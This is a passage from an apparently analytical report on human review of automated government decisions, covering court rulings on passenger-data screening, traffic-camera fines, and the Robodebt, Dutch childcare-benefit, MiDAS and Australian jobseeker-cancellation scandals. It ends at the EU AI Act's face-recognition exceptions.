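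*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, concerned the EU's passenger-data directive, under which national units compare travellers' records with databases and risk criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive already required individual review of matches "by non-automated means", and the CJEU upheld the directive by reading it strictly. Member states must give reviewers clear rules, the units must document each review, and authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the machine's. The court had figures showing that reviewers rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019.

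This review must precede any measure, whether or not the traveller complains, so it supports both the collective and the individual veto. If the reviewers stopped work, the authorities could not lawfully act on the matches. A legislature could not simply delete the requirement, because the court derived it from the Charter in 2017. But the court's reasoning depended heavily on the margin of error in automated analysis, so more accurate software could weaken the rule here too.

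The judgment's second line of reasoning depends less on accuracy. The court excluded self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that people might be unable to use their right to a remedy under Article 47 if nobody could tell them why an opaque system had picked them out.

France's Constitutional Council took a similar view of self-learning software, but accepted administrative decisions made by algorithm alone. Its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 concerned the reform that created an exception to the old French rule for such decisions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. It may not base such a decision on sensitive data. The Council also held that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, intelligibly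 and in detail, how the system worked in their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

That ban covers fewer systems than it seems to, because many AI models stay fixed between updates and an authority could approve each version before using it. The duty to explain is a greater obstacle, since the explanation a model generates may not match what produced its decision.

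The Council also relied on a person's right to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. Parliament would risk a new constitutional challenge if it removed this safeguard.

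## How traffic cameras made machine-issued penalties lawful

Authorities used traffic cameras to fine millions of people long before courts considered algorithms that cut benefits. Camera fines are the longest-running example of a mass penalty with little human judgement in each case. In many countries an official still looks at the photograph, even where the system is reputed to be fully automatic. Legislators made mass fining possible by reducing what that official has to decide and leaving other questions to an appeal, which few people bring.

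### From the camera to the fine

Since 1990 the Netherlands has handled minor traffic offences under a separate law, known as the Mulder Act after the committee that proposed it. De Wilde and Nauta (2025) published the first evaluation of the whole act, *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*. They found that machines detect about 75% of the offences, but an officer checks every camera photograph by hand.

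When a fixed camera records a car at 10 km/h over the limit in a town, the photograph goes to the Central Fine Collection Agency (CJIB), where an officer decides whether it shows an offence. Software then applies the fixed tariff of €90, plus a €9 charge, and the agency sends the notice to the registered owner. Police officers assess the photographs from mobile radar, according to CJIB's *besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request.

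The owner can pay the fine or appeal to a public prosecutor for free. If the prosecutor rejects the appeal, the owner can go to a district judge after paying a security deposit, and then to an appeal court if the fine is above €110. If the owner does nothing, the fine rises by 50% after the first reminder and then doubles after the second, so €90 becomes €270.

St. Louis, Missouri, used people at more stages. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's decision in *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), a contractor's employees watched videos of cars at red lights, picked out possible violations and looked up the owners. A police officer reviewed each video before the owner received a $100 notice. Such police review is common in the United States.

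| Step | Netherlands | France | St. Louis, until 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the offence | Camera | Camera | Camera and contractor's employee |
| Finding the owner | Software | Software | Contractor's employee |
| Deciding that an offence took place | CJIB or police officer | Police or gendarmerie officer | Police officer |
| Setting the amount | Fixed tariff | Fixed tariff | Fixed at $100 |
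| Hearing an objection | Prosecutor, then judge | Prosecution officer, then judge | City lawyers or municipal judge |

In all three places, no fine goes out until an officer acts, but the officer has little to decide. Under the Dutch act, the officer has to establish only that the offence took place. A criminal court would also ask whether the driver was to blame or had a good reason. A driver who was rushing someone to hospital would normally have to raise that on appeal.

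### How the law removed the need for judgement

Before 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding received an offer to settle. If the driver ignored it, the state had to summon them to a hearing with a judge, a prosecutor and a clerk. The Mulder Act moved minor offences from criminal to administrative law and made the fine payable unless the recipient appealed, so the state no longer needed a judge when a driver did not respond.

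The number of fines rose from about 2.5 million in 1992, when the act first covered the whole country, to 12.6 million in 2007, then fell to 7.9 million by 2024. Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025* reports about 7.6 million for 2025 and attributes the latest fall partly to equipment being replaced. Many US states made a similar change by treating camera violations as civil matters. France kept speeding in criminal law but lets payment close the case, which has much the same effect.

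A photograph of a number plate does not show who was driving. Dutch law solved this by making the registered owner liable whenever the police had not identified the driver at once. In 2024, 94% of fines were based on the number plate, and police had stopped the driver in the other 6%. Companies received more than two million fines that year. The prosecutor must cancel an owner's fine if someone used the vehicle against the owner's will, if a business had rented it out for no more than three months, or if the owner had already sold it. A signed statement from the real driver is not enough to have the fine cancelled. Dutch courts still require police to fine the driver if they had a realistic chance to stop the car.

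Fixed tariffs meant that no one had to set each person's fine individually, and they gave ministers a simple way to raise money. De Wilde and Nauta found that tariffs had risen by more than 220% since 1994, while consumer prices had risen by about 70%, and that some of the increases were meant to close budget gaps. In a 2026 answer (available from 1848), the responsible minister conceded that traffic fines were out of balance with fines for ordinary crimes, but rejected the spending cuts needed to correct this.

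A person is supposed to consider everything else on appeal, but much of that work is also standardised. The Dutch prosecution service, Openbaar Ministerie (2023), has a book of ready-made paragraphs for rejecting speeding appeals, including one for owners who argue that average-speed cameras violate their privacy. About a third of appeals to the prosecutors still succeeded in 2023.

A dispute about vehicle registers showed how little judgement Dutch law requires before a fine. The vehicle authority, RDW, compares registers every day to find vehicles without insurance or a valid inspection. In 2015 an appeal court held that no authorised officer had imposed one of the resulting fines, because it believed that the process was fully automatic and that nobody had adequately ruled out special circumstances. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the Supreme Court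 overturned that judgment in February 2016. The Supreme Court held that the power to fine does not depend on first looking for special circumstances. De Wilde and Nauta report that an RDW officer does decide on each fine, but after this ruling the officer has no general duty to look for reasons not to impose it.

### What the courts objected to

Joost Falk was fined 240 guilders, about €109, because someone driving his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian. He named the driver, but thought he would never recover the money because the two had fallen out. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that holding car owners liable violated the presumption of innocence. It accepted that the rule served road safety and noted that he could challenge the fine before a court with full powers. It also agreed with the Dutch Supreme Court that the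 owner only has to pay, without being blamed for the driving, and that the penalty is limited.

British law holds the driver responsible but requires the registered keeper to say who was driving. Refusing is an offence, which carried a fine of up to £1,000 at the time of *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). In that case, one keeper had admitted under this threat to being the driver, and the other had refused to answer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that there was no violation. It reasoned that people who keep cars accept certain duties, that the police may ask only who was driving, and that keepers have a defence if they could not reasonably have known. Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, called it "an extremely dangerous approach" to let prosecutors use confessions obtained by threat of punishment.

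In *Krumpholz v. Austria* (2010), however, the court found a violation where an authority had fined a car's owner as the speeding driver after he did not reply to its letter (Human Rights Law Centre, *‘Deeming’ Traffic Offences Breaches Right to Presumption of Innocence and Silence*). The Dutch act avoids this problem because the owner pays without being found to have driven. In 2012 the court ruled for two French motorists who had been denied the means to contest camera fines (Global Highways, *EU rules in favour of two drivers in France* (2012)). A state that moves the human decision to an appeal must therefore make that appeal available in practice.

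Owner liability also depends on an accurate register. Romet, a Dutch man, reported his driving licence stolen in 1995, but the authorities did not invalidate it until 1997. In the meantime, vehicles he did not own were registered in his name. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, and he received €9,000, according to NJCM's *European Court*. The court still accepted fines based on register checks, provided the person can contest them.

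American challenges have more often succeeded. Minneapolis fined the owners of cars photographed running red lights and presumed that they had been driving. In *State v. Kuhlman* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against the city because its ordinance conflicted with state law, although MPR News' *Supreme Court rules PhotoCop unconstitutional* (2007) described the judgment as a constitutional ruling. State law required traffic rules to be uniform, punished only drivers for running a red light, and required prosecutors to prove who was driving. The city then dismissed all pending camera citations, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *City of Minneapolis dismisses all pending Stop on Red citations*. A state legislature could remove this obstacle by changing the law.

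In *Tupper*, the court held that the St. Louis ordinance violated due process by relieving the city of its duty to prove who drove. The ordinance presumed that the owner had been driving and left the owner to prove otherwise. The court applied the stricter rules for criminal cases, partly because a violation added two points to a driving licence and carried a $100 fine, which many people would not consider small. On the same day, the court struck down the ordinances in Kansas City and St. Peters because they treated running a red light like a parking offence, without licence points (Johnson (2015), in *Red-Light Cameras Hit Road Bump in Missouri Court Ruling*).

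None of these rulings required more human judgement before a fine. A police officer had reviewed the St. Louis videos, but the court still held the ordinance invalid because the videos did not show who was driving. The court suggested also photographing drivers, which the City of St. Louis' *Missouri Supreme Court Deems St. Louis Red Light Safety Camera Ordinance Invalid* (2015) presented as guidance on running such a programme. Owners who win such a case may therefore face more surveillance without any change in the official's task.

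### How a 1% error rate goes uncorrected

Dutch vehicle owners appealed against just over 6% of fines in 2023, and fewer than 1% of fines reached a judge. A third of the appeals succeeded, so prosecutors cancelled about 2% of all fines, or roughly 170,000. The cancellation rate is a poor measure of error, because some cancelled fines were correct when the agency sent them, such as fines on rental cars that the prosecutor could later transfer to the customer, and some owners paid fines that were wrong.

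Audits and investigations can reveal errors that appeals miss. An audit of Baltimore's speed cameras found that more than 10% of the tickets it examined from 2012 were wrong. The city did not publish the result, but The Baltimore Sun revealed it in 2014. The newspaper had earlier found a speeding ticket for a car stopped at a red light, even though the city's process included a police review. In New York in 2024, AI cameras on buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, including some 870 for cars parked legally.

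Most people do not challenge a wrong fine because the likely saving is not worth the time. The average Dutch speeding fine in 2024 was €77.07, according to Rijksoverheid's *Overtredingen 2024 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2025). Suppose an appeal takes two hours, and the owner values that time at €20 an hour and sees an even chance of winning. The appeal would save about €38.50 on average but take €40 worth of time, so it makes more sense to pay. If the fine were €300, the same appeal would save €150 on average.

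Suppose an authority issues one million fines of €77 and 1% of them are wrong. In the middle column below, wrongly fined owners are assumed to appeal and win about as often as Dutch owners in general. In the last column, they are assumed to appeal five times as often and usually win.

| | Average appeal and success rates | Higher appeal and success rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong fines | 10,000 | 10,000 |
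| Owners who appeal | 600 (6%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Wrong fines cancelled | 200 (one third of appeals) | 2,400 (80% of appeals) |
| Wrong fines left standing | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| Money wrongly kept | €754,600 | €585,200 |

Even under the more generous assumptions, appeals leave 76% of the errors uncorrected. An authority that counted only successful appeals as errors would report an error rate of 0.24%, about a quarter of the true rate. Courts may not help much either, since under the *Mathews* test one owner's €77 weighs little against the cost of extra safeguards for everyone.

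One advantage of mass enforcement is that a single fault often affects many cases in the same way, so authorities can correct them together. In 2024 a technical error gave the wrong road type in about 20,300 Dutch speeding cases. The authorities had already sent most of the notices when they found the error, but they withdrew all of them and re-entered the cases, so the owners did not have to appeal individually. Regular audits of random samples could find more faults like this.

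Mistakes by individual officials are harder to correct in bulk, and they can be very common. Van Oosten (2025), then the Dutch justice minister, told parliament that assessors had rejected 32% of the official reports they examined for minor criminal offences in 2024. Having an official write up each case therefore does not guarantee quality, but the figure does not show that cameras are more accurate, because those reports concern a different procedure.

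### Safety benefits and repeals

The main argument for cameras is that they prevent deaths and injuries. A Cochrane review found that speed cameras reduced fatal and serious injury crashes by 11% to 44%. Some before-and-after studies overstate the effect, because authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually high number of crashes, which would have fallen anyway. Still, the evidence for a real benefit is good, and a legislature could reasonably accept some wrong €77 fines in return. It would be harder to justify not looking for those wrong fines and refunding them.

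Even so, voters and legislatures have repeatedly removed cameras. Houston's voters rejected red-light cameras in 2010, the Texas legislature banned them in 2019, and Ontario banned speed cameras in 2025. In Missouri, only Hannibal still had red-light cameras after the 2015 rulings, according to a state survey published by the US road safety agency NHTSA. These decisions show that the public can stop automated enforcement while elections and courts still work. Stopping it is harder when the budget depends on the fines, as the Dutch government's refusal to lower them shows.

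### How far the precedent extends

Dutch officials use the Mulder Act for traffic offences that are "ethically neutral", meaning that anyone might commit them by mistake and the driver's intention does not matter. The offence must also be objectively provable and must not have caused injury or damage. A parliamentary document on EU Monitor sets similar criteria for administrative fines in general, including clear rules with little moral content, fixed tariffs and no need to record repeat offenders. Fare dodging may not meet these criteria, and benefit fraud would not, because an accusation of fraud usually depends on what the person knew and intended.

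Cameras that detect phones and missing seat belts are starting to test the limits of machine-issued penalties, because identifying a phone in a driver's hand requires interpreting an image rather than measuring a speed. In the Netherlands, CJIB officers also check the phone photographs. The new cameras accounted for 79,014 of 134,752 phone fines in the first four months of 2026, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*. There were about 165,000 phone fines in all of 2024. New South Wales in Australia has used similar cameras to enforce seat belt rules since 2024.

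AI can already interpret much more complicated facts than those in traffic-camera cases, so the main limits on extending the precedent are legal and political. The European Court of Human Rights accepted owner liability for a small fine that the owner could fully contest, and Missouri's court was stricter once the penalty included licence points. Neither judgment gives much support to automating the loss of someone's income. But a legislature could copy the method by defining a breach so that intention is irrelevant, making a registered person liable, fixing the penalty amount and offering human review only on appeal.

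The Dutch register checks caused hardship even though the rules were simple. Some people had scrapped a car or left a dismantled moped in a shed without telling RDW. They received a new fine for lack of insurance every three months, followed by surcharges, and some went to jail for not paying. RDW now sends warnings, phones people with repeated fines and imposes insurance fines only twice a year. CJIB offers payment plans, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) announced a trial of free payment reminders. Officials thus regained some discretion, but mostly in collecting the fines and after years of hardship.

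In principle, the officers who check the photographs could also collectively block fines by refusing to impose them, since the agency relies on them for each one. But the work for fixed cameras is concentrated in one CJIB unit, while about 500 bodies report offences to the wider system. The chief prosecutor can also suspend an officer's power to fine, after consulting the officer's employer, if the officer's performance is thought to require it. An officer who refused to fine for reasons of conscience could therefore lose the power to decide any case.

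## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS

Most camera fines are small and depend on one measured fact, whereas a benefit debt can run to thousands and depend on what a person earned, paid or intended over many months. Authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan nonetheless pursued such debts in bulk during the 2010s, and all three later had to repay people they had wrongly accused. Australia and Michigan had taken staff out of most cases. Dutch officials handled the files throughout but applied a ruinous rule with little resistance.

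### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. According to the Australian Computer Society, the Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income, taken from tax office figures, by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

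Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income. Under simplified rules close to those of the time, the benefit is A$540 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Second half of the year (13 fortnights) | What happened | What averaging assumed |
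|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$540 | A$30 |
| Benefit due in total | A$7,020 | A$390 |

Although she owes nothing, the system would claim the difference of A$6,630. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to A$7,293.

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. People without standard full-time hours were unlikely to do so, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

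For years, the department had used tax data to find discrepancies, but its staff investigated them and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work, and often had to find payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply, or did not understand what they had to provide, the system used the average. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 investigations a week, roughly as many as the department had previously carried out in a year.

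Requiring an official to check the pay records would have made that scale very expensive. If each check took three hours, 20,000 cases a week would have needed about 1,900 full-time staff. The checks would also have shown that many of the debts did not exist, and the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

### Warnings inside the Australian government

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, reports that the Department of Social Services obtained legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. In January 2015 the Human Services minister was briefed that the law might need to change, and Social Services repeated its concern over the following weeks. The government went ahead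 without changing the law.

Others objected once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in 2017 to warn that the department was claiming money people did not owe. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that year that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his rulings helped only the people in those cases. He had an individual veto, which could cancel one debt but could not stop the department from issuing others.

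### How Robodebt ended in law

Deanna Amato learned of her supposed debt of about A$2,750 after the government took her tax refund to pay part of it. She sued, and the department recalculated the debt as A$1.48. In November 2019 the government consented to a Federal Court order declaring the original debt invalid, because the decision-maker had no evidence that could support the conclusion that she owed it. The demand would have been just as unlawful if a human official had signed it based on the same income average.

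The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income that month, and in 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Counts of the people affected vary. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while Clayton Utz's *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* puts the later class action at about 648,000 members. The Federal Court found that the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from them.

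That class action, named after its lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, led to a first settlement. Justice Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement, including legal costs, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money was interest for certain members who had paid invalid debts, and the government also accepted declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

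The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, used its powers to obtain internal documents and question ministers and officials. Its report made 57 recommendations and concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, alongside poor design and the suppression of concerns.

The documents also changed the litigation by giving claimants evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. Lawyers appealed against the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay more. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the original settlement and approved a new one, calling the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". About 125,000 registered claimants will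 share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). With costs, the settlement comes to A$548.5 million, and SBS puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect these payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The plan was to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), so that the compensation would not reduce recipients' later benefits. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

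The law on automated decisions has changed much less. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to monitor and audit it. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but on these two it promised only to consider a law and an agency. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but no statute had followed by August 2025. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which deems a computer's output to be the decision of a department head, remained in force after the scandal.

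### The Dutch rule that took everything back

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error and sent the riskiest to an official for review. The model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official could not see why an application had scored highly, so the review lacked information that the European guidelines now treat as essential.

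The model, the best-known part of the scandal, selected only some of the families. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of every parent who used them. In one case in 2014, they cut off about 300 families without individual evidence against most of them.

The office then demanded amounts that ruined these families. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unpaid costs, she would have had to repay about €420. Officials instead demanded the whole €10,000, reasoning that a parent who had not paid her full share, or could not prove it, had no right to any benefit that year. They also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them an ordinary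 payment plan.

Parents could appeal to human judges. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with the tax authority that the statute did not allow it to demand less than full repayment. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could weigh the circumstances and recover only part of the benefit. Parliament had not amended the relevant text, so for years officials and judges had had discretion that they believed they lacked.

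Some people inside the authority objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the families of the 2014 case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had done parents an "unprecedented injustice" and that parliament and the courts shared the blame. The government resigned the next month.

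The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. It imposed another fine of €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters that the tax authority used across tax and benefit cases. Both fines rested on general rules, such as the need for a legal basis, because a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions was of little use to parents whose files an official had handled. Since one part of the state was paying another, the fines mattered mainly as official findings of wrongdoing.

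### Compensation and reform in the Netherlands

More than 69,000 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government had assessed them all by the end of 2025. It has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication site, every recognised parent received at least €30,000, and the average after the full assessment was €40,400. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the government reported that 14,805 parents failed a quick first check but were recognised in the full assessment, and another 92 were recognised only after lodging an objection.

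Parents whose losses exceeded these sums can claim more. The foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month, but Palmen wants at least 675 so that everyone entitled to extra compensation has an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). By October 2026 the government expected to miss that date, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). A bill sent to parliament that month would set clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

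The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) responded by letter to press reports that the state may be overcompensating some people. The flat minimum of €30,000 will exceed some parents' losses, but calculating every loss individually would have taken even longer.

The state's liability is still growing. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the judgment a week later.

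The most important Dutch legal reforms gave officials and judges more room to depart from a rule. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, which lets the authority set aside a rule that would have very unfair results. The Council of State admitted in 2021 that it had kept to its strict approach for too long, and in 2022 it announced that courts would examine more closely whether a decision's harm was proportionate to its purpose. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. The old system already had several reviewers, so it makes sense that none of these changes just added another.

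### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced its computer system MiDAS in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers reported. When it found a mismatch, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or if MiDAS scored the answer as an admission, it recorded a finding of fraud.

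In many cases no employee looked at the evidence. Yet fraud requires intent, and a person does not admit to fraud by no longer checking an old account. Claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly over three months, which creates false discrepancies just as Robodebt's averaging did.

The penalty was four times the benefit, on top of repayment. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

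The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and then reviewed past cases. In the first 22,427 cases it reviewed, 93% of the findings were wrong.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap between the two groups suggests that staff caught many false accusations, but it does not measure exactly how much they helped, because the groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with a person involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. Together, the groups contain about 44,000 false findings of fraud.

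In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants sued officials and companies that had worked on the system. A federal appeals court held that the officials were not immune from the due process claim, because it had long been clear that the state must give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property. The ruling let that claim proceed but awarded no money.

In a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided four to three that people can sue a state agency for damages when it violates their due process rights under the state constitution. The dissenters thought the legislature should decide whether to create such a remedy. The state settled for $20 million a few months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million it should not have collected.

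Michigan also adopted one of the clearest human-decision rules in American law. Since reforms passed in 2017, the agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The same reforms reduced the penalty for a first offence to the amount of the benefit. The rule has a good trigger and a demanding standard of review. It is weaker on who decides, since "agent" could include a contractor. It also sets no minimum time for the examination, and the legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

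### Whether the lesson held in Australia

Australia had a chance to apply the lesson of Robodebt before the Royal Commission reported. Jobseekers on benefits must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has tracked whether they do. After repeated failures, a jobseeker can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. A jobseeker whose benefit is cancelled loses at least four weeks of income and must apply again.

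Before 2022, the law required cancellation if a jobseeker persistently failed to meet these obligations and an official found no reasonable excuse. In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may". An official now had to consider whether the person had an excuse and then whether cancellation was appropriate. The official explanation of the bill gave the example of somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

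The computer system did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official still looked at the excuse and recorded a failure if it was inadequate. The system then cancelled the payment at once, without anyone considering the second question. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found these cancellations unlawful.

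An official therefore took part in each of these cases, but only in answering the first question. Officials had no opportunity to use the discretion that parliament had just created, and the ombudsman found that they did not try to. Section 6A did not help the government, because it is not evidence that anyone exercised that discretion.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful decisions against 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,450 each. The ombudsman judged the repayment process unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove losses that the government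 had caused.

The numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, but the unlawful cancellations continued for a year after the Royal Commission's report. The 2022 law had also required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fair procedure, bias and privacy. The department drafted one, but the Royal Commission's recommendations then became a reason to delay it, so that it would fit the wider government work on automated decisions. In late October 2026 DEWR still had only a draft, on which it had consulted in September.

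The Point (2026), an Australian news site, reports that the government's December 2025 budget update set aside A$44 million to fix the system, largely for human decision-makers. In August 2026 the department head, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures and several other penalties would stay paused until the safeguards were ready, probably in early 2027.

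Two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports more than 80,000 of these cancellations in one year before the pause. In the second report, the ombudsman noted concerns about their legality too, and cited press coverage of an analysis suggesting that the government had illegally cancelled more than 300,000 people's payments.

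Duggan promised better guidance for decision-makers and tested software for the resumed penalties, but mentioned the commitment to human involvement only for those still paused. On these figures, the extra human involvement is going first to a penalty that caused roughly 440 cancellations a year, while one that may cause 80,000 has already restarted. Cost is a poor excuse for that choice, since spending a full hour on each of 80,000 cases would require about 50 full-time staff.

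### What a person would have had to do

Software had a different role in each case, and so did the people who worked with it.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Jobseeker cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What software did | Calculated and raised debts | Selected some files for review | Found fraud and imposed penalties | Cancelled payments |
| What officials did | Little, unless the person responded | Examined files and demanded repayment | Nothing in most cases | Judged the excuse |
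| What went wrong | Averages served as proof | A small fault cost the whole benefit | Silence counted as intent | Nobody used the discretion to be lenient |
| What stopped it | A lawsuit | A change in case law, then parliament | Criticism and a lawsuit | A pause by the department |

A rule requiring a person to examine the evidence would probably have prevented most of the harm in Australia's debt scheme and in Michigan. It would have exposed the missing evidence and slowed both systems down. Better software would also have helped, since current AI models would readily detect that dividing a year's pay by 26 misstates irregular earnings, and could request and read the payslips. Both schemes failed at arithmetic and at handling evidence, and the case for keeping a person in charge of those tasks is weakening.

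In the Dutch case, officials had read the parents' files and judges had heard their appeals, and a more accurate system would have applied the all-or-nothing rule to more families. The parents needed someone to conclude that the repayment demand was indefensible and refuse to make it. Officials had the practical opportunity to do so, since no demand went out without their work. But most of them seem to have believed that the law left them no choice and that they were dealing with fraudsters, and they worked for an authority under political pressure to be strict.

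People within the Dutch and Australian governments objected, but they did so separately, and their superiors could ignore a memo or lose a single appeal without changing course. Officials did not refuse together in any of the four cases. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a collective veto, but the orders looked lawful and routine to most of the people carrying them out, so the cases don't show how the same officials would respond to a plainly tyrannical order.

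## Face recognition in public places: authorisation and human confirmation

Real-time remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. Because a match in a crowd can lead to a police stop within a minute, lawmakers have required human decisions at two points. Someone may have to authorise the search before police switch the system on, and someone may have to confirm a match before police act on it. EU law uses both, while British police rely mainly on the officer who receives the alert.

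### The EU ban and its three exceptions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act has banned the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes the Act online, gives them as:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
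- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in an offence that is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

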